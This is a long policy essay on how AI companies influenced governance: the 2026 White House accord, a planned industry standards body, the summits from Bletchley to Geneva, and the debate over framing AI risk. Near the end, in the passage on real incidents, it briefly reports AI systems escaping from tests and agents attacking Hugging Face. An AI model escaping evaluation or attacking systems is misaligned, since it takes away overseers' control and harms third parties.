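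The accord is firmer than the Seoul text about who checks a company's work, but weaker about what the company must do with a dangerous model. It has no thresholds, no duty to publish anything and no promise to stop. The last omission matters because several executives had spent the month calling for slower development. Zuckerberg, whose company did not want a slowdown, wrote the first draft. The Associated Press's *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes him as distancing Meta from those calls.

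Amodei would probably have had to accept an accord without a slowdown, or no accord, whoever wrote it. Trump said the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology, and he would hardly have signed a text that slowed it. Zuckerberg's draft had more influence on the choice of audits and boards over, say, published test results or a government inspection, which a different author might have tried to include.

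Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It has no penalties and originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, after a meeting between the companies and a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company should do three things by 31 December 2026: form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. (The December list names SpaceX where the September reports name xAI. Both are Musk's companies.)

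The dates make the accord stronger, since outsiders can now see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. There is still no deadline for the auditor to finish. Companies are also to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards in place, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against.

### A regulator without a government

Five days before the lunch, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to found a body of their own, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies had not said how it would enforce its standards.

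Their model for the planned AI body is FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. The AI body would have no government oversight, so it would lack the check that stops brokers from writing rules purely for themselves.

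The companies reportedly wanted federal oversight. Their first plan included it, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a proposal for an industry-funded regulator that would answer to the SEC. If this account is right, the government, not the companies, removed the oversight. But the account comes from people familiar with the plan, who may have wanted the companies to look willing.

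The accord's signatories promised to hire auditors without saying who was qualified to be one, and the planned authority could decide that. But the reported plan does not include Meta, Nvidia or xAI, so the three developers involved could end up certifying the people who audit their competitors. Stigler would have expected established firms to want that sort of power. The authority could equally raise the standard of audits that would otherwise be worthless. Much would depend on who sat on its board, and nobody had announced that.

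### The Dumfries House Principles

One way to keep companies from writing their own commitments is to have someone else write them. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his foundation's headquarters in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then ran confidential talks, and on 4 December it published ten principles at Buckingham Palace. Participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities.

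It is unclear how much of the framework the Ditchley Foundation wrote. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) credits the foundation with writing it but adds that companies helped to draft it. In *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the foundation claims only to have "facilitated" the discussions. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), describes the guidelines as developed with the companies.

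The text shows signs of more than one author. Its opening principle, that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", could have come from any company's policy team, but other principles probably did not. Thesis9 describes a call to let people have a human review the most serious AI-assisted decisions, in fields such as health and justice, and a warning that data centres built without consulting local people may prove environmentally or politically unsustainable. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) also reports a call for developers to address "potential existential risks".

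The trade-off for this breadth is that the principles require very little that anyone could check. "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" sets no threshold, and a company can agree with it without changing any releases. The document has no deadlines or auditors, and Ditchley states that it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for safe AI, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

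An independent host therefore had more effect on which subjects the text covered than on what companies had to do. The EU Code's outside drafters got companies to accept outside evaluation, but a company that refused to sign still had to comply with the AI Act. Companies that walked away at Dumfries House would have lost only an invitation to the palace.

### Delaying the law or drafting it

Critics see voluntary commitments as a way to put off legislation, and the federal record in 2026 gives them considerable support. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the September accord a stopgap for the federal legislation that Trump opposes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the accord made self-regulation Washington's response to the summer's hacking incidents. David Sacks wrote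 on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Companies sometimes show the motive openly. In 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat a voluntary federal agreement as compliance with state rules.

However, a voluntary commitment can only forestall a law that would otherwise have passed. Trump opposed new AI safety rules before Zuckerberg started writing, and Speaker Johnson described agreement in Congress as "elusive". The accord may have relieved some of the pressure on legislators in the weeks before the midterm elections, but no evidence shows that any bill lost votes because of it.

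People who see commitments as a first draft of law can point to several that became law. Biden's order turned the White House list into duties, and the Seoul frameworks have counterparts in the EU Code and SB 53. The accord's signatories also accepted that putting its measures into law might eventually make sense. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a step towards a standard of self-regulation, while Amodei and Zuckerberg called it "a start". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House commitments among the existing building blocks of a federal system. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that OpenAI's plan would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

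Two companies can sign the same voluntary commitment with different intentions, one as a sincere first draft and the other as a delaying tactic. How a company responds when legislatures take the next step is better evidence of its intentions than whether it called the commitment a first step. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI tried to soften its effect and a year later proposed a national version of such laws. Meta signed the Seoul commitments and then refused to sign the EU Code, which made many of the same duties enforceable.

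When voluntary commitments become law, they also tend to keep their form. The EU and California each turned voluntary frameworks into legal duties, but developers still write the frameworks. This gave officials a workable law sooner than if they had designed their own thresholds, which they lacked the knowledge to do, but it left the most important choices with the companies. If Congress copied the September accord into law as it stands, every developer would have to hire an auditor but would still choose the controls that the auditor checked.

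## What companies did at the international summits

The Seoul commitments came out of a series of summits where AI executives meet ministers and heads of government. The first was at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, followed by Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Over that period, the hosts shifted the agenda from extreme risks towards investment and economic development. AI companies attended every summit and many liked the new direction, but the host governments had their own reasons for choosing it.

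### Who got a seat

The UK government published lists of the organisations taking part in the first two summits, grouped by type. The table counts the entries in its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) and *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists, including the host governments.

| Official class | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 | 20 |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | 18 |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 |
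| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 121 | 50 |

These are counts of organisations, not people, and the classes are loose. In the Bletchley list, Google and Google DeepMind have separate entries, and Oxford University appears three times, once under its own name and twice through its institutes. Officials classed EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, as industry. They put Cohere for AI, Cohere's research arm, under academia and civil society, along with a British government agency that funds research. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which builds language models, moved from the academic class in 2023 to the industry class in 2024.

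Moving these few entries would not change the overall pattern. Academic and civil society bodies slightly outnumbered industry at Bletchley, while industry had twice as many entries at Seoul. The hosts may not have intended this. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the invitation list as the same for both summits, so some of the difference may come from who accepted. The Seoul list also looks incomplete. It names 20 governments, but 27 countries and the European Union signed the ministers' statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

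American companies were the largest national group among industry attendees at the Bletchley summit. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 industry bodies there had their headquarters in the United States.

The figures for Paris are much rougher. The organisers invited almost 1,000 people, including political leaders, executives, campaigners, researchers and artists, according to an AFP report in Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025). The summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* adds that 700 stakeholders joined working groups beforehand and that the organisers consulted 800 "companies and civil society organizations", but it doesn't say how many of the 800 were companies. The New Delhi summit was larger still and included a public exhibition, so industry's share of seats would mean little there.

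### The protest over Bletchley

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union federation, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Ekklesia lists the American AFL-CIO and the European and international union confederations among the signatories. In its press release, the TUC complained that the summit was a "closed door event" dominated by Big Tech and focused on speculative risks instead of present ones. The British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI not just tech bros* quotes the letter's description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited".

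The UK government said in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that a "small and focused discussion" required a limit of about 100 participants. The summit would concentrate on misuse of the most advanced models and loss of control over them, while other international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were already working on bias, misinformation and job losses. Matt Clifford, one of the summit's organisers, also cited the size of the venue, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Clifford expected a roughly equal split of places between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society.

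Officials offered other ways to take part, including a roundtable for civil society groups, question sessions held on social media and four preparatory events. The partners for those events were three learned institutions and techUK, a trade association for technology companies.

Academia and civil society had the most entries on the guest list, which gives little support to the charge that Big Tech dominated the summit. The Mozilla Foundation was on the list, and Computer Weekly names Mozilla as a signatory of the letter. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme also gave one of eight first-day roundtables to elections, bias, crime and inequality, so the agenda was not entirely about extreme risks. But the unions had a good case, because the small venue explains why the government limited numbers but not why it included 40 industry bodies and no trade union.

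### The smaller meetings

Attendance lists also don't show differences in access. On Bletchley's second day, Sunak held two sessions for selected guests, one with governments and one with leading AI companies, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023). The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises three other roundtables from that day, all chaired by ministers. The session with companies produced a separate short statement on safety testing. Neither document attributes a remark to any company.

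The leaders at the Seoul summit met by video. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme included reports from "a limited number of participants" on how they were meeting their Bletchley commitments. Meta, OpenAI and Samsung were among the companies that joined, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. Developers could therefore describe their own progress directly to heads of government, while most academics and campaigners had to wait for the ministers' meeting the next day.

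The European Commission's *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné* records that President Macron received European leaders and chief executives together at the Élysée Palace on the first day of the Paris summit, then hosted a working dinner. The leaders' plenary was the next day. If executives changed any leader's mind at these summits, they most likely did so in meetings like those on the first day, and nobody has published a full record of such meetings.

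### What companies said and promised

Companies made their firmest promises in their own documents. Besides the safety commitments, the Seoul summit produced an AI Business Pledge on spreading the benefits of AI fairly. The Korea Times (2024) reports that six Korean companies and eight foreign ones, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, made the pledge at a side event.

The leading developers wanted different things from the Paris summit. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) reports that OpenAI said Europe would not get investment in AI infrastructure until it made its rules friendlier to innovation. An OpenAI executive also described competition with China as "democratic AI versus autocratic AI". Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that democracies should stay ahead, but he also wanted the next summit to address AI's risks and economic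 effects. He called Paris a "missed opportunity" because he thought it had not treated the dangers urgently enough. The unions had used the same phrase about Bletchley, which they thought was too concerned with speculative dangers.

Macron's main success was raising money. France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The largest came from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield rather than from developers of AI models.

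At the New Delhi summit, a group of frontier developers and Indian AI companies voluntarily committed to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in different languages and settings. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, had already published usage statistics in 2025. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani each announced investments of at least $100 billion.

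### Looking for company wording in the declarations

No sentence in the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris declarations can be traced to a particular company using the published documents, though a few passages can nearly be traced to one.

The best candidate for company influence on the Bletchley declaration is its definition of frontier AI. Governments defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, which is nearly what British officials had written in their introduction to the summit. Those officials acknowledged building on definitions "used by various civil society and corporate actors", but didn't name them. There is a clearer sign of company influence in the summit programme, which included a roundtable on how developers should "scale responsibly", another echo of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, though the phrase did not appear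 in the declaration.

At Seoul, ministers agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The day before, companies had promised to set their own thresholds. The ministers' sentence on thresholds probably came from the same negotiations as the companies' promise, but it is not clear from this who suggested it.

Changes to the Paris summit statement are easier to trace because drafts leaked. Hersey reports that an early draft committed signatories to "clear monitoring" of progress on the companies' voluntary commitments. In the draft in Transformer's *Leaked*, dated 30 January 2025, this had become "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The final statement kept the weaker wording. References to the work of the international network of safety institutes also disappeared during drafting.

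The change was convenient for developers, since several of the Seoul signatories were about to miss their deadline, but the comments on record came from governments. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that member states discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and that the final version reflected their feedback. The first two meetings came before the leaked draft, so a government could have asked for the softer sentence. A company could also have asked French officials for it privately, and these papers would not show that.

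Other parts of the leaked draft look even less like the work of large developers. Its priorities included "avoiding market concentration", and it mentioned protecting intellectual property, which OpenAI and Google were trying to limit elsewhere. The emphasis on open models suited Meta and Mistral, but France and India wanted it too. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) also describes drafts that weakened the language on human rights, jobs and the environment, and gave the United Nations more prominence at the expense of the OECD. Companies may have welcomed the weaker language, but the shift from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, to the UN looks like bargaining between governments.

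Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the Paris statement. The United States and Britain did not, and Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance.

### Who moved the programme away from safety

The move began before Paris. The British and Korean governments added innovation and inclusivity to safety as priorities for Seoul, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The ministers' statement from Seoul, dated 22 May 2024, calls the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", so France had dropped "safety" from the title almost nine months before its summit and well before Donald Trump won the US election that November.

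According to Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025), the Élysée wanted to make France and Europe heard and to avoid "just a conversation between the US and China". Trust in AI was only one of the summit's five topics, alongside AI for the public interest, work, innovation and culture, and global governance. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The host chose this emphasis deliberately, and the analysis on eTrade for all also describes France as steering the summit away from the earlier safety agenda.

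The Paris summit's statement had been ready for a week when Vice President Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, so American remarks there came too late to shape it. Within hours of the closing speeches, the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for AI, as part of an annual work programme it had prepared beforehand. OpenAI's remarks that week therefore probably don't explain the decision, though the longer lobbying campaign against the law might.

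Companies had an earlier opportunity to influence France. Bouverot had co-chaired a government commission on AI, which reported in March 2024. Its members included Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Both men had publicly played down catastrophic risk, and they could have influenced Bouverot's views long before anyone drafted a summit text. But the French government chose the members, who also included academics and a trade unionist, and it already wanted a national AI industry. No published evidence shows that either man asked for a different kind of summit.

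India also had its own reasons for calling its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organising it around "people, planet and progress", which fitted its existing policy of using cheap digital services for development. After the Paris summit, Amodei had asked for more attention to risk, so at least one leading developer did not get the programme it wanted.

The dates therefore suggest that the hosts were the main cause, but the new programme did make companies more important to them. A host that wants investment announcements needs executives to come and make them, whereas a safety declaration mainly requires other governments to sign. Investors and developers can then affect what a government does without proposing any text, because officials know what might keep them away.

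### Preparing for Geneva

Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The minister responsible, Albert Rösti, said its main aim is to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is leading the preparations.

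The Swiss government's preparatory consultations for the 2027 Geneva AI summit are open to businesses, researchers and civil society, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Digital Watch reports in *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* that at a workshop in April 2026, officials moderated and an employee of Swisscom, the mostly state-owned telephone company, helped run the smaller discussions.

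The association digitalswitzerland, which has more than 130 member organisations from business, universities and the public sector, has a more formal role. Its *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* (2026) describes the association as an official partner that can "contribute directly to shaping it", apparently meaning the summit. The association also worked with the communications office and the consulting firm Accenture to coordinate a national AI plan as a contribution to the Geneva summit. Managers from OpenAI and Microsoft spoke at the plan's launch, according to digitalswitzerland's *Digital Gipfel Schweiz 2026* (2026). Their speaking there is weak evidence that they shaped the plan, which is about Swiss policy, not the text that governments will sign.

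Sponsors may also pay part of the summit's cost, which the Swiss government estimates at about 6 million Swiss francs. The Swiss Federal Council promised in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that sponsors' money would not affect the summit's direction, agenda or political results. It did not say whether it would publish the sponsors' names and payments, and outsiders would need that information to check the promise.

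## Whether companies changed which risks governments attend to

Companies can influence a government without asking for anything specific if they affect which dangers its officials worry about. This is called framing, the choice of which risks, comparisons and words define a policy problem. An official who sees AI mainly as a possible aid to terrorists will want weapons experts to test the largest models, while one who sees it mainly as software that unfairly rejects job applicants will want rules for employers.

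Critics disagree about whether warnings of future catastrophe serve the companies' interests. Some say these warnings draw officials away from harms people already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of workers. The editors of *Nature* took this view in 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. (An existential risk could end in human extinction or something about as bad.) Others say companies dismiss catastrophe as hypothetical so that governments will leave them alone.

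### Companies on both sides

In 2022 OpenAI asked the EU to narrow its planned rules on AI in hiring and education. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told US senators that AI could go badly wrong and suggested licences for the most powerful models. Two weeks later Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics can fairly point out that OpenAI sought lighter duties for existing harms before proposing heavier ones for harms that had not yet occurred.

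Others in the industry argued nearly the reverse. Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, said in May 2023 that governments shouldn't regulate AI until it had caused meaningful harm. The investor Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI a moral panic that June. Nick Clegg made the distraction argument during the Bletchley summit in November, saying that speculation about the future should not crowd out nearer problems. He ran policy at Meta, which opposed limits on open models.

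A company's choice of argument seems to have depended partly on its business. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models on their own servers, so they could accept rules for the largest models more easily than Meta, which released its model weights for others to download.

### The term "frontier AI"

The best evidence that companies influenced how governments framed AI risks is the term "frontier AI". In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for what it called frontier AI. Eight of its 24 contributors listed an affiliation with a company or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI. The paper called for safety standards, registration of developers and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. It also said that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough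 protection, that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems too, and that rules drawn up with private expertise might favour industry.

Twenty days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, which Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described as perhaps "the first true A.I. lobby". Anderljung and colleagues had defined frontier models by how dangerous they might be, while noting that some contributors preferred to define them by how advanced they were. The Forum chose the second definition, and British officials then used wording very close to the Forum's.

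| Text | What makes a model "frontier" | Did it cover models already on sale? |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | It could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety | Probably not |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | It can do many tasks and exceeds the most advanced existing models | No, if read literally |
| British summit papers, autumn 2023 | It can do many tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Yes, the best ones |
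| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The same, plus some specialised AI that could cause harm | Yes, the best ones |

*Frontier Model Forum*, the joint announcement published by Google, and the UK government both used the phrase "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and compared models' capabilities with those "present" in the most advanced models. The officials did not name the corporate definitions they had built on, but the Forum's is the closest known match, so the companies probably supplied some of the wording.

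Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* goes further and credits OpenAI with coining the term. That overstates OpenAI's role, because most contributors to the July paper worked elsewhere and Anthropic had written that March about safety research on "frontier" systems.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that terms like this can affect what governments do because they determine what a policy covers. In July 2023, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, complained that "frontier model" was a moving target that left existing models out of regulation. British officials partly addressed this complaint by adding "match" to "exceed" in their definition, which then included the best models of the day. But the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, left less advanced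 general models and low-risk specialised systems outside its scope, and would not normally have covered a landlord's tenant-screening software.

The term appeared in the summit papers, but the proposals for licences and registration did not. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments asked developers only for "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans. This suited companies that wanted attention without binding rules. Yet the framing also singled out those companies for scrutiny, which makes it an odd choice for anyone hoping to escape regulation altogether.

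### What governments wrote at Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) reproduces the text that 28 countries and the European Union agreed. One paragraph, of about 105 words, covers risks in daily life. It lists human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and several other concerns, and says that addressing them is necessary and urgent. The next paragraph, of about 180 words, covers frontier AI. It names misuse and loss of control, mentions possible "catastrophic" harm and says that understanding these risks better is "especially urgent".

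The declaration's passages on daily life and frontier AI differed more in follow-up than in length. On daily life, governments welcomed work that other bodies were already doing. On frontier AI, they set themselves an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies to deal with them, and they planned another summit. The declaration doesn't mention surveillance, and it mentions employment only in a list of fields where people already use AI.

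Governments also did not adopt the companies' most alarming language. The declaration doesn't mention extinction or existential risk, although the heads of three leading developers had signed a statement about extinction five months earlier. British officials called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" in their discussion paper. Some of the dangers that governments did emphasise, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, were already familiar in 2023, so sorting the declaration's risks into present and future harms exaggerates how separate the two were.

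The British government defended its narrow agenda by saying that other processes already covered present harms, which was reasonable in principle. Within Britain, it pointed to its white paper on AI regulation. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, replied that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes". The government had therefore left present harms to a domestic process that would not make binding rules about them.

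In the US and the EU, attention to catastrophic risks didn't stop governments from acting on present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both safety tests for the largest models and discrimination in housing and hiring. The AI Act, which the EU agreed on that December, set duties for developers of advanced models and for employers who use AI to choose staff. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later said exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers. It adds that neither side of the dispute pays enough attention to harms in poorer countries.

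Later events also count against the simple theory that talk of catastrophe distracted officials from discrimination. If it had, officials should have turned their attention back to discrimination once they worried less about catastrophe. In the United States the opposite happened. An administration that dislikes regulation can neglect both kinds of harm. The Trump administration played down catastrophic risk in 2025, and in its AI Action Plan it also told the national standards agency to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk.

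### "Hypothetical" risks and Newsom's veto

Some opponents of California's SB 1047 argued that catastrophe was hypothetical. The bill included rules on safety plans and would also have required developers to be able to switch off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz mostly argued that the bill was impractical. Meta told Senator Scott Wiener in June 2024 that the bill would discourage open-source releases and relied on standards that did not exist. Andreessen Horowitz said in August that its thresholds were arbitrary and would burden start-ups. Other opponents questioned the risks it addressed. Yann LeCun of Meta wrote on X that the bill was based on an illusion of existential risk. In a letter from the House science committee's Democrats, Zoe Lofgren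 told Wiener that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation and discrimination. Wiener told KQED that the danger was "not science fiction at all" and that people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons.

On 17 September Governor Gavin Newsom asked an audience at a technology conference which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, the same two words Lofgren had used. Twelve days later he vetoed the bill. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) praised federal guidance on "demonstrable risks to public safety" and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days, but he did not call catastrophe hypothetical.

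Newsom agreed with the bill's opponents on several points. He thought it might hold back innovation, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He also complained that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. This objection fit what companies had been asking legislators to do, which was to regulate uses of AI instead of models. But a civil rights group might also have welcomed it, since most of the harm from discrimination comes from critical decisions about people.

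Newsom sided with Wiener on the main question, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action" and that he disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve. He was open to a California-only law, which most of the industry opposed. He also warned that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. If correct, that warning would justify a wider law that also covered the start-ups Andreessen Horowitz invests in.

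Newsom's veto gave the bill's corporate opponents the result they wanted, but his reasons only partly matched theirs. The closest match to his language is a letter from Lofgren, a member of Congress who represented part of Silicon Valley. She may have heard the argument from companies, but academics who worried about discrimination had been making it for years. Newsom signed an AI safety law in 2025, and if he already expected to sign one when he vetoed this bill, he also had his own reasons not to call the risk imaginary.

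### The race with China

Newsom didn't mention China in his veto message, although Michigan Public (2024) reported the veto against the background of "the global AI race". The only race he mentioned was the one "to regulate a technology still in its infancy". Competition with China was a much more important argument in Washington, and companies relied on it heavily in their submissions on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Four months later the White House titled the plan *Winning the Race*.

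Governments framed AI as a contest for national leadership before companies did, although official policy can look as if it took that frame from a company. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Trump signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI in 2019, and the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Trump made "global AI dominance" official policy in January 2025, before the companies filed their submissions.

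Still, people from technology companies had helped shape the official focus on competition with China years earlier. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned in its 2021 final report that China could overtake the United States. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Congress and the administration chose the members, and many officials already saw China as a rival by then.

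The Trump administration already believed it was in a race with China, but companies probably had more influence over what it thought winning required. OpenAI said that the United States would lose without fair use of copyrighted work, Anthropic that the country would lose by selling China too many chips, and Meta that it would lose by restricting open models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued in 2025 that America would win by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Huang met Trump that July, and within days the government said it would allow sales of the H20 chip again. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Huang may well have persuaded the administration that selling chips to China was a way to win.

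### Scientists, donors and real incidents

Officials could also have learned to fear catastrophe from people outside the companies. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, began to warn of catastrophe in 2023. The third, LeCun, isn't worried. Other academics are sceptical too. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), for example, critically re-examines two prominent predictions of disaster.

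Alexander also points out that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. This is strong evidence that Amodei's fear is sincere. (Alexander's claim that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company fits Hinton less well, since he worked at Google until 2023 and left in order to speak freely.)

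A company can benefit from a warning it sincerely believes, and it can bring officials a worry that began elsewhere. The British government had already said in its national AI strategy of September 2021 that it took the long-term risk of uncontrolled general AI seriously, though its white paper of March 2023 concentrated on innovation. Thousands of people had signed an open letter that March calling for a pause in AI development, and Hinton resigned from Google at the start of May, so the scientists' warnings were already in the newspapers when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. Their joint statement afterwards mentioned "existential threats", and Sunak announced the summit two weeks later. The executives probably didn't create the worry, but the meeting gave them a chance to press it with the prime minister.

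Charitable donors had influence through the people and organisations they funded. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told *Politico* that the network was steering legislators towards speculative dangers. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the programme was independent of its funder's views. That December *Politico* reported that RAND, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy during the year, had helped draft parts of Biden's executive order.

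These donors are hard to separate from the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. But the foundation was concerned about AI before either company succeeded commercially, and it also funded groups that wanted stricter rules than the companies did. *Politico* reported in the same month that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which defended the programme as independent of the companies. A small office with one AI specialist is likely to adopt much of that person's view of the subject, but nobody has shown that the fellows' offices paid more attention to catastrophic risks than similar offices without fellows.

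By 2026 governments also had real incidents to consider. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) connects that September's alarm to a resignation at Anthropic and to an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In 2023, when officials had mostly forecasts, demonstrations and open letters to go on, Britain organised a summit about loss of control. Three years later, systems had escaped from tests, and the White House responded with a voluntary accord. The amount of evidence therefore can't explain how much attention governments paid, and who was in office mattered more.

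### Public concern and official agendas

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction theory on the public in three online experiments in 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The experiments involved 10,800 people, most in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

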